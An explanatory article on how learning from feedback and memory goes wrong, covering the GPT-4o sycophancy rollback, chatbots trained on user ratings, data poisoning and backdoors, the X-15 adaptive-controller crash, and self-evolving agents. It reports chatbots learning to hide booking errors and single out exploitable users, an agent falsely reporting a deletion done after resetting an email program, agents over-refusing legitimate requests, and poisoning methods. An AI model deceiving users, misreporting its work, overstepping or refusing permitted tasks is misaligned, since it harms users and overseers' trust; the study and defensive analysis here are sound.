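On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and affirmed their views even when it shouldn't have. It also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first explanation of the model's sycophancy, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2 May 2025) is more detailed and more cautious. The update combined several changes, including changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback, and it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had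 been keeping sycophancy in check.

Suppose, for example, that the primary reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while two new rewards each give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

| Rewards used | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Primary 80%, one new reward 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Primary 60%, two new rewards 20% each | 6.8 | 7.2 |

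The honest answer still scores higher if either new reward is added alone, but flattery scores higher if both are added. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, so this example illustrates the company's explanation but does not confirm it.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required for deployment measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

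The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on similar evidence. The measures OpenAI lists for these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and product usage. If people give high ratings to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a test that counts them.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that OpenAI's Model Behavior team found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. According to four employees cited in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, users in the A/B test preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily. In both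 accounts, OpenAI gave the user data more weight than the testers' doubts.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

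### How much of the blame belongs to users' ratings?

Sycophancy can also come from earlier stages of training. Developers usually train a language model on large amounts of text, then on example answers, and then on people's preferences between answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy after each major stage. After training on example answers, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

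One of the models, OLMo 3, agreed with users' opinions 79.6% of the time after training on example answers and 81.8% after preference training. This rose to 93.5% after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Sycophancy can therefore rise even when the reward doesn't use user ratings, though the cause is unclear from this comparison.

These models learned from fixed collections of preferences, so we can infer little from the results about a reward based on live ratings. The results also don't rule out the GPT-4o update as a cause of that model's sycophancy. The previous version of GPT-4o was less sycophantic, so something in the update must have made the model more sycophantic, whatever caused its earlier tendencies.

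*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why preference training sometimes raises sycophancy and sometimes doesn't. If, among the answers a model might already give to a user who has stated a belief, those that endorse the belief earn a higher average reward than the others, training at first makes endorsement more common, and if they earn a lower one, training makes it rarer. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from increasing. To use this penalty, developers would have to distinguish sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right.

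Endorsement earns a higher reward if people prefer it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four assistants made by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. When simulated users pressed them to accept wrong answers, the assistant told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the assistant with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Then 200 people discussed policy with one of the assistants, and 198 others got feedback from one on emails they had written. People rated the accurate assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between assistants.

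But the two sycophantic assistants did not score significantly higher than the one with no special instructions. Ratings like these would push a candid model towards ordinary politeness but would not clearly reward it for becoming sycophantic. Each study had only about 50 people per assistant, so it could have missed a small reward for sycophancy.

In another experiment, people showed a clearer preference for sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say their choice had given the most useful advice. A company that measured success by return visits would have chosen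 the sycophantic chatbot.

### Can a model learn to exploit only some users?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on good or bad ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with a model that its developer had already trained to be safe, then trained it in rounds, using the ratings from each round's conversations.

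| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to do something harmful | Support for the plan | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking software returns an error the user can't see | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or to discourage the user from booking |
| User is unsure about a harmful act | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
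| User asks a political question | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Every user in these experiments gave ratings that rewarded it, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the first situation with a population in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice and the rest rated it poorly. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from details of their background and gave harmful advice mainly to them, even when the background did not describe them as gullible.

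Harm of this kind is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users were exploitable, and the chatbot gave harmful advice in 90% of its conversations with them and in none of the others, 1.8% of all conversations would be harmful. Someone who read 100 conversations at random would have a 16% chance of finding no harmful ones. A standard test might also miss the problem, because its prompts don't resemble messages from the affected users. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained chatbot's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

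The experiment shows that ratings can create this incentive, but not how many real people would give such ratings. It used small models, mainly one with 8 billion weights, though the same pattern appeared in one with 27 billion. Meta's later test on live users partly fits the concern, as hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But users may also have given more hearts because they found a warmer tone comforting.

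### Did users teach Tay to be racist?

Unlike the feedback in these examples, data poisoning is a deliberate attempt to corrupt the system. An attacker inserts data to make a learner behave as the attacker wants. People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an early case. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and claimed that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within about a day, Tay had posted racist and antisemitic messages and Microsoft had taken it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft executive Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability he did not describe.

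Many of the worst posts involved no learning. Users found that Tay would post whatever they typed after telling it to "repeat after me". Tay generated other posts itself. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, whom it called the inventor of atheism. The idea may have come from users or from the public data Microsoft used in building Tay.

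Showing that users taught Tay would require evidence that their messages changed its replies to other people who had not asked for offensive content. Microsoft's explanation did not include logs or technical details that could settle whether this happened. Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users can make a public chatbot post offensive messages, but only weak evidence that they can change what it has learned.

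### How much poisoned data does an attacker need?

A few hostile contributors can matter because honest feedback on any one subject may be scarce. For example, a chatbot's developers might collect a million ratings, of which 200 concern a particular medicine. If a hostile group adds 300 ratings that favour a false claim about it, those 300 make up 0.03% of all ratings but 60% of the ratings about that medicine.

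Developers can increase an attacker's influence by how they prepare the data. Only 0.1% of real replies had a heart, so Han and colleagues selected training examples to raise the share to 10%. A reply with a heart was therefore about 110 times as likely to enter the training data as one without. This is a sensible way to learn from rare events, but it also gives more influence to anyone who leaves hearts in bad faith.

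Estimates of how much poisoned data an attacker needs vary with the type of training. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr reported in 2023 that an attacker would have to corrupt roughly 5% of a set of human preferences to plant a reliable backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. That would be a lot of data for an outsider to control. Developers usually use the preferences to train a reward model, then use that model to train the chatbot, so the backdoor has to survive both steps.

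Later work on other kinds of training found that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones might require more examples.

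A single user may also be able to corrupt a model just by writing prompts and rating the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), by Almog Hilel and colleagues, describes an attack in which the user gets the model to produce either a false statement or a harmless one, and gives the false one a good rating. In the experiments, training on such ratings made the model more likely to produce the false statement for other people, even without the attacker's prompt. The attack added invented facts and a tendency to write insecure code. It works only if the company trains on these ratings without filtering them out, and companies rarely publish enough about their filters for outsiders to judge how likely that is.

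Williams and colleagues point out that a backdoor can arise without an attacker. Their chatbot behaved normally until it encountered cues that a user was exploitable, just as a poisoned model does until it encounters its trigger. A developer who searched only for malicious accounts would miss this kind of backdoor.

### What each defence misses

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Waiting before counting a rating helps when a mistake becomes obvious later, as when a traveller reaches the airport and finds no booking. But some mistakes never become obvious to the user, like the false beliefs that people still held at the end of their conversations with Claude. Satisfaction can also last for the wrong reasons. For example, people reportedly returned more often to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Han and colleagues add that long-term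 signals such as continued use are harder to predict from individual replies. Waiting also slows the correction of ordinary mistakes.

Ratings from independent reviewers avoid some of these problems. A model usually has no information about the paid reviewer who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor the answer to that person's weaknesses, as it can with a user who has described their life to it. It can still learn tricks that work on reviewers in general. Reviewers also need information that users lack, because a reviewer who sees only the conversation, and not the error from the booking software, will be fooled as easily as the customer.

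Developers can also change how they combine independent ratings with users' reactions. In Meta's experiment, the reward was a weighted sum, so enough predicted hearts could make up for a less helpful reply. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only if a reply's helpfulness score is high. This should discourage pointless goodbyes, but any fault in the helpfulness score would also affect which hearts count.

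Limiting each contributor's influence works against attackers with few accounts. If the 300 hostile ratings of the medicine came from three accounts and only five ratings from each account counted, 15 would remain, or about 7% of the ratings on that subject (assuming the limit removed none of the 200 honest ones). If they came from 300 accounts, all would remain. A limit could also discard useful reports from a diligent user, such as a pharmacist who corrects many answers. It also doesn't stop people from sincerely rewarding harmful advice, because each may contribute only one rating.

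Filters that remove unusual ratings catch careless or isolated contributors, but they can miss coordinated ratings, which agree with one another and can look like a consensus. They can also remove an honest warning about a rare fault because it looks like an outlier. If 199 passengers give a robotaxi five stars and one reports that it illegally passed a school bus, a filter might discard that complaint even though it is more valuable than any of the other ratings.

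Developers can instead filter by content, removing conversations in which the system behaved badly regardless of the rating. Han and colleagues tried this with unsafe replies and found that it helped only marginally. Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced harm, but none of the four filters they tried was clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

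In therapy conversations, the filter flagged most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained. Adding safety examples did not help much either, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. But they improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which could have given developers false confidence.

Human experts can notice problems that nobody has thought to measure, as some of OpenAI's testers did, but their judgement is useful only if it can stop a release. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Experts also have little time to review updates as frequent as Composer's, and they are unlikely to find harm that affects 2% of users unless they look specifically at those users' conversations.

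Handling bad feedback may become harder as companies adapt their systems to smaller groups. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer trained for particular organisations, whose coding practices differ from the average. Such a version could suit a customer's work better, but it would learn from fewer people, so each careless or hostile user would have more influence over it. The customer's programmers might be the only experts able to notice the problem, and their reactions would also be the training data.

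## What can go wrong when a machine adapts while it is operating?

A controller is the part of a machine that determines how hard it pushes, steers or brakes. An adaptive controller also measures how far the machine is from where it should be, and uses this error to adjust its own settings. It does this within seconds, so nobody can test the new settings before the machine uses them. By comparison, even Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves time to test each version of Composer before customers use it.

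Engineers developed the method for aircraft. According to lecture slides by Hovakimyan, a control researcher at the University of Illinois, autopilot designers in the early 1950s found that one fixed group of settings did not work at every altitude and speed.

### A setting that only goes up

Suppose a delivery robot has to travel at 1 m/s whatever it is carrying. Ten times a second, it measures its speed and changes it by k × e. Here e is the desired speed minus the measured speed, and k is a setting called the gain. With k at 0.3, the robot tries to remove 30% of the error each time. A heavy load weakens its response, so the designers let it adjust k:

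k(next) = k(now) + g × e²

The adaptation rate g, here 0.1, sets how quickly k changes. If errors persist, k rises and the robot responds more strongly. Once the error reaches zero, k stops changing.

But no speed sensor is exact. If the readings are wrong by 2 cm/s, at random in either direction, e² averages at least 0.0004 even when the robot is driving well. Each reading then adds about 0.00004 to k. Because e² is never negative, k never decreases, and it climbs from 0.3 to 1 in under half an hour.

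Whether 1 is too high depends on how quickly the motor responds. The designers assumed it responds immediately, but in the real robot each correction arrives one reading (a tenth of a second) late.

| k | If the motor responds at once | If corrections arrive one reading late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | The error shrinks by 30% per reading | The error dies away after a slight overshoot |
| 1.0 | The error disappears in one step | The speed swings up and down without settling |
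| 1.2 | The error overshoots, then dies away | The swings grow by about 10% per reading |

Above 1, the swings increase e², which raises k further and makes the swings grow faster. The rule strengthens the corrections when errors are large, even though the corrections are now causing those errors.

A single mishap can do the same damage much faster. If a kerb holds the robot still for 0.7 seconds, e is 1 for seven readings and k rises from 0.3 to 1, even though no value of k would have freed the robot.

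### Why quiet operation can be dangerous

Most adaptive controllers adjust several settings at once. Suppose the robot also estimates the force it needs to hold its speed as r + b × v, where v is the speed, r is constant friction and b × v is resistance that increases with speed. The true values are r = 4 and b = 6, so the robot needs 10 newtons at 1 m/s.

At 1 m/s, any values of r and b that add up to 10 give the right force, including r = −20 and b = 30. While the robot stays at that speed, its data don't keep the estimates near the true values, and sensor noise can push one up and the other down without causing a visible error. If the robot then speeds up to 2 m/s, it needs 16 newtons, but with r = −20 and b = 30 it would apply 40.

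Control engineers call data persistently exciting if they vary enough, in every period, to determine all the settings. Let φ be the list of signals that multiply the settings, here 1 and v. The data are persistently exciting if there is a length of time T and a number α above zero such that, for every starting time t,

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI, integrating from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix. For this robot, the condition means that the variance of its speed must stay above some fixed positive amount in every window of length T. A robot at constant speed fails it. Driving at many speeds on the first day is not enough either, because the condition applies to every later window too.

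In 1985, the control theorist Brian Anderson analysed a pattern called bursting. The settings drift during quiet operation until the machine becomes unstable and starts to shake. The shaking supplies the varied data that quiet operation lacked, so the settings move back towards good values and the shaking stops. Then the drift begins again. An operator who sees a few seconds of shaking between weeks of smooth running could easily conclude that the machine had fixed itself.

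Designers can prevent this by making the robot vary its speed slightly, though this uses more energy and increases wear. They can also pause adaptation while the data are uninformative, but then the robot can't adjust to slow changes such as tyres losing pressure.

### The Rohrs counterexamples and the remedies

By about 1980, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers would keep a machine stable. The proofs assumed that there was no noise and that the designer's model had the right structure. In 1985, Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein published simulations in which these assumptions did not hold. Their controller treated the machine as having a single response that took about a second, but the simulated machine also had faster dynamics that the model left out.

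This machine would have been stable with a fixed gain of up to about 17. With the adaptive controller, a constant command and an oscillating disturbance were enough to make the gain drift until the system became unstable. The disturbance repeated about 2.6 times a second. At that frequency the machine responds exactly half a cycle late, so a correction pushes in the wrong direction. Karl Johan Åström, another control theorist, argued that a more informative command would have prevented much of the trouble.

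Researchers developed several remedies, shown here as they would apply to the delivery robot's gain.

| Remedy | Rule for the robot | Effect of sensor noise on k | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Never let k exceed 0.8 | k rises to 0.8 and stops | If corrections arrive two readings late, the robot is unstable above about 0.62 |
| Leakage | At each reading, move k back towards 0.3 by 0.1% of the gap | k settles at about 0.35 | If a heavy load has raised k to 0.6, half of that increase is gone after about 70 seconds of smooth driving |
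| Dead zone | Change k only if the error exceeds 5 cm/s | None | The kerb still raises k to 1 |

Designers often combine these remedies. With both a bound and leakage, k would stop at 0.8 while the robot was stuck at the kerb and then gradually return towards 0.3. But each depends on a number the robot can't safely work out for itself, such as the longest possible delay or the largest likely noise. If the designers get that number wrong, the protection may fail.

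### An adaptive controller on a rocket plane

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that, on its highest flights, flew above most of the atmosphere and then glided back. Its control surfaces had little effect in thin air, so a controller needed a high gain there. In the dense air lower down, the same gain would have made the aircraft unstable.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the MH-96, an adaptive control system that flew 65 times on one of the three X-15 aircraft. The system raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a set size.

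Pilots found the aircraft with the MH-96 much easier to handle outside the atmosphere and during re-entry than the two with fixed gains. In a simulator, the MH-96 could stabilise versions of the aircraft that pilots could not control unaided. It compensated for faults so well that pilots noticed only one of ten electronic failures. This made flights safer, but it also meant a pilot could be flying with a fault and not know it.

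The MH-96 used the absence of oscillation as evidence that a higher gain was safe. During development, engineers found that slack in the control linkages could hide small oscillations. When little was moving, the gains drifted too high, and the controls shook as soon as a larger movement took up the slack. The engineers reduced the shaking by slowing the servos (the motors that move the controls) and making the gains fall faster.

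Other signals also caused the system to set the gain wrongly. Electrical noise could reduce the gain, and on one flight it left the aircraft responding so poorly that the pilot switched to manual control of the small steering rockets. A large command could overload the electronics and mask the oscillation, so that the gain rose when it should have fallen. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

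### The accident of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force was flying the aircraft with the MH-96 when he lost control of it. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of an experiment starts arcing (sparking) and disturbs the electrical system until 10:33:53 |
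| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned rocking of the wings, banks too far, and the nose starts to drift right |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers, which steady the aircraft |
| 10:33:05 | He switches to direct control of the steering rockets with the left-hand stick |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The spin ends and the aircraft is diving upside down |
| 10:34:37 | The control surfaces start swinging to their limits at 26° per second, their maximum speed |
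| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams was killed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The electrical fault came first. NASA's managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment, because they did not consider it critical to the flight. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance, and they criticize the MH-96's design for letting a failure interfere with his control. But the disturbance ended 44 seconds before the surfaces began to swing, so it did not drive that oscillation directly.

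Accounts differ on why the pilot, Adams, missed the drift in his heading. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft, Sometimes the Rocket Plane Wins*, the original investigation named vertigo as a contributing factor because nothing else seemed to explain it. Barshi and colleagues treat this as speculation and found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the climb or the experiments. They put more weight on a cockpit instrument with two modes. Adams had switched it to the less common mode, but his later control movements fit the usual one. His workload was also extremely high, and a controller on the ground told him at 10:33:01 that his heading was "going in the right direction".

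The adaptive controller, the MH-96, contributed most clearly to the accident seven seconds after the aircraft left the spin, when it began the oscillation that produced the destructive loads. According to NASA, the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so when control of one used up all the available movement, the pilot lost control of the other. Barshi and colleagues think the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had turned the MH-96 off when he changed sticks, as he was supposed to. They also think the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction.

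### Would a modern controller have saved the aircraft?

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), simulated the aircraft and its controller, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces. The simulation reproduced the drift in heading, the spin and the oscillation, but not the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin.

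The simulation shows only that such a fault could have led to a similar crash. The researchers worked from the radio transcript because they had no recorded data from the flight. A lasting weakness in one control surface also only roughly approximates electrical noise that came and went in under three minutes. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data instead and gives a larger role to the electrical and instrument failures that influenced Adams's decisions.

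Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a newer controller. It uses settings prepared in advance for different flight conditions, and an adaptive part compares the aircraft's motion with a reference model (a description of how the aircraft should respond). When a control surface reaches its limit, the controller subtracts the resulting error before adapting, which avoids the mistake the delivery robot made at the kerb. With this controller, the simulated aircraft recovered from the same fault and completed its manoeuvre.

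They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such controllers. That goes well beyond what a simulation of one kind of fault can show. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more careful and discusses how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the instability. It says the new design accommodates limits on how far the control surfaces can move. But the X-15's surfaces also had a maximum speed, and in NASA's account that limit was central to the earlier losses of control.

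Guarantees for adaptive controllers always come with conditions of this kind. *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, by Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, proves a guarantee for aircraft that move between flight conditions, which is in the last row of the table.

| Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| The error shrinks to zero | The model has the right structure and there is no noise |
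| The settings also reach their true values | The same, and the data are persistently exciting |
| Errors and settings stay within some limit despite noise | The controller uses a remedy such as leakage, and the noise and unmodelled effects are small enough |
| The same across changing flight conditions | The commands change slowly enough |

Proving that a machine will stay within a limit may not be enough, because the limit can be higher than the machine can withstand. Dydek and colleagues report that the loads on the X-15 as it broke up were 15 times the force of gravity vertically and 8 times sideways. Designers therefore also test controllers under conditions the proof does not cover. For example, Gibson and Annaswamy designed an adaptive controller for a hypersonic aircraft assuming a rigid body, then tested the controller with a flexible body and time delays.

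### When a prediction changes what it predicts

If a machine adapts by retraining a neural network, its designers often have no such proof. *Online ML Self-adaptation in Face of Traps* (Töpfer, Plášil and colleagues, 2023) describes problems that arose in a simulated farm, where drones hover over a field to scare off birds and share a charger with too few places. A network predicted how long each drone would wait for a place. The researchers retrained it in rounds, each time on data from a simulation that had used its latest predictions.

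The predicted waits could swing between short and long. When the network predicted short waits, drones arrived with low batteries, took longer to charge and made the waits longer. The next version learned to predict long waits, so drones arrived early, charged quickly and made the waits short again. This feedback loop resembles those in hospital records, except that it oscillates. Training on data from several past rounds stopped the swings.

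The researchers compared the network with two fixed guesses. These are the results with 12 drones, where a drone survives if its battery never runs out:

| Predicted wait | Drones that survived | Crop damage |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 time steps | 7.7 | 32% |
| Always 100 time steps | 12.0 | 81% |
| Neural network | 11.3 | 24% |

When the researchers tried other fixed guesses, they found that always predicting a wait of about 35 steps worked about as well as the network, which had seemed the best choice overall. The true wait depended on what the other drones would do next, which the network could not observe, and better predictions had little effect on the outcome. A farmer who used the network would have accepted the risk of swings for almost no benefit.

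Learning was more useful when the drones had to predict how many birds would attack two and a half hours later. Crop damage was 25.6% with learning, compared with 34.7% under the best rule that ignored the future. The simulated birds followed a daily pattern that didn't depend on the predictions, so retraining could not set off the same swings.

Another way to limit the risk is to do most of the learning before the machine operates. In 2025, Sunbochen Tang, Haoyuan Sun and Navid Azizan at MIT presented a drone controller that learns from earlier flight data how wind affects the drone and which update rule suits it. In flight, the controller uses that rule to adapt to the wind. In simulations, the drone strayed from its planned path about half as much as it did with the other methods tested, including at wind speeds missing from the training data. The simulations could not reveal problems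 caused by any delay they left out.

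## Do AI agents become less safe as they store experience?

An AI agent can also change its behaviour while it operates, even if its language model's weights stay fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Software can alter any part of the scaffold between tasks. According to the survey, self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes into deployed systems.

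The simplest way to do this is through memory. After a task, the software saves a record of the agent's actions, a short lesson or a piece of code that the agent can run again as a tool. When a new task arrives, the software searches for entries about similar tasks and pastes the closest few into the prompt. The agent's output y for a task x is then

y = f(θ, x, M(x))

where f is the language model, θ its weights and M(x) the entries retrieved for that task. θ never changes, but a different M(x) can produce a different y.

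### How one bad entry gains support

Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent saves every conversation that earns five stars.

1. A customer demands a refund for a jacket he has worn for a year. The agent pays, he gives five stars, and the software saves the conversation.
2. Another customer asks where her parcel is. The search returns the jacket conversation, because both customers were unhappy about an order. The agent offers a refund she hasn't asked for, and she gives five stars.
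3. The software saves this conversation too, so the next complaint may retrieve two examples of a successful refund.

The agent offered the refund in the parcel conversation only because of the jacket entry, so that conversation isn't independent confirmation that refunds work, even though it looks like it. The memory doesn't show whether the customer would have been just as happy with a tracking number.

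Saving only successful conversations makes this worse if the measure of success is poor. Suppose an agent saves only conversations rated five stars, and handles each new one by copying a random entry saved from the previous batch. If refunds earn five stars 90% of the time and other answers 50%, the odds of a refund grow by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 with every batch. If 10% of customers get refunds at first, 17% get them after one batch and 68% after five. Without the five-star filter, the share would stay at 10% on average.

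Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, saw safety decline abruptly in simulated customer service. They ran an agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. That one rewarded mistake apparently caused the decline, though ten test queries in one scenario can't show how often this happens.

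An entry can also be wrong about what happened. In *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers interacted with live agents, several agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes one such agent, Ash, which had no tool for deleting the email. Ash reset its entire local email program instead and reported the problem solved. The email was still in the inbox, and Ash had cut off its own access to it. If software saved such a report as a success, an agent later asked to delete an email could retrieve instructions to reset the email program.

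### How closely agents copy what they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely three agents copied outputs stored in their memories. One agent wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one classified attacks on computer networks. The language model was most often GPT-4o-mini, and only the agents' memories changed. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output.

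This helps when the stored output is right. To test the effect of wrong outputs, the researchers compared the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same examples with the correct paths filled in. The agent with uncorrected memory did worse, and when it stored everything it did, the gap widened over time because its errors became examples for later tasks. In another test, the researchers added noise to the starting memory and prevented the agent from storing anything new. Its performance still dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

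Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy, not safety. A stored example can be correct and still lead an agent to the wrong response if it should refuse the new task.

### How harmless experience reduced refusals

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents become less safe when they learn only from harmless tasks. They used two memory designs and kept the model's weights fixed in both. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable sequences of steps from a fixed collection of tasks and then freezes the memory. With ReasoningBank, the agent evaluates its own work after each task and adds lessons from its successes and failures. At each step, the agents retrieved the three most relevant entries from memory.

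The web agents built their frozen memory from 812 ordinary tasks on realistic copies of shops, forums and other websites. The researchers then tested them on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, and 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench. Other agents used SafeAgentBench to plan actions in a simulated household, learning from 269 harmless tasks before facing 269 hazardous ones. The table shows the percentage of test cases in which each agent behaved unsafely, before and after it received the frozen memory.

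| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
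| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. Some of the increases are small enough to be chance, but it is very unlikely that all 21 would rise by chance. With ReasoningBank, the rates rose early and no model returned to its starting level. In a longer run of over 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%, or roughly 20 more unsafe responses among the 657 cases.

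To find out why, three annotators examined cases in which retrieved experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In one household case, the task was to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. The agent retrieved lessons on activating key components, locating objects before moving them and dividing a task into steps. It explained how each lesson applied and then planned to put the burning candle in the cabinet.

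None of these lessons is harmful, but they came from tasks the agent was right to carry out, so they describe how to proceed but not when to stop. The annotators attributed at least 83% of the BrowserART cases for each model, and at least 61% of the household cases, to this bias towards action. In the rest, the retrieved entries mainly helped the agent put its answer in a usable format.

Long prompts can weaken a model's performance, so the researchers replaced the retrieved entries with extra instructions of about the same length. On BrowserART, GPT-4o behaved unsafely in 37% of cases without memory, 51% with ReasoningBank and 38% with the extra instructions. Results for the other four models in this test were similar. The content of the entries therefore mattered much more than their length. Retrieving more entries also made agents less safe, even though each entry was harmless.

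### Why stored refusals led to over-refusal

A deployed agent will sometimes get harmful requests, so its memory could contain refusals as well. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by mixing 50 harmful tasks into the harmless ones and controlling what the agent saved from them. On the web, a GPT-4o agent that saved only successful executions of harmful tasks became steadily less safe. Saving refusals, alone or with executions, prevented much of this decline, but the agent then completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks. Three other models showed a similar trade-off in the simulated household, where saving both refusals and executions gave intermediate results.

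The researchers interpret the drop as over-refusal, meaning that the agent turns down requests it should accept. This is likely when an agent retrieves stored entries by their resemblance to the current request. If an agent has stored a refusal to reset the password on someone else's account, a customer's request to reset her own password may retrieve that entry, because the two requests share most of their words.

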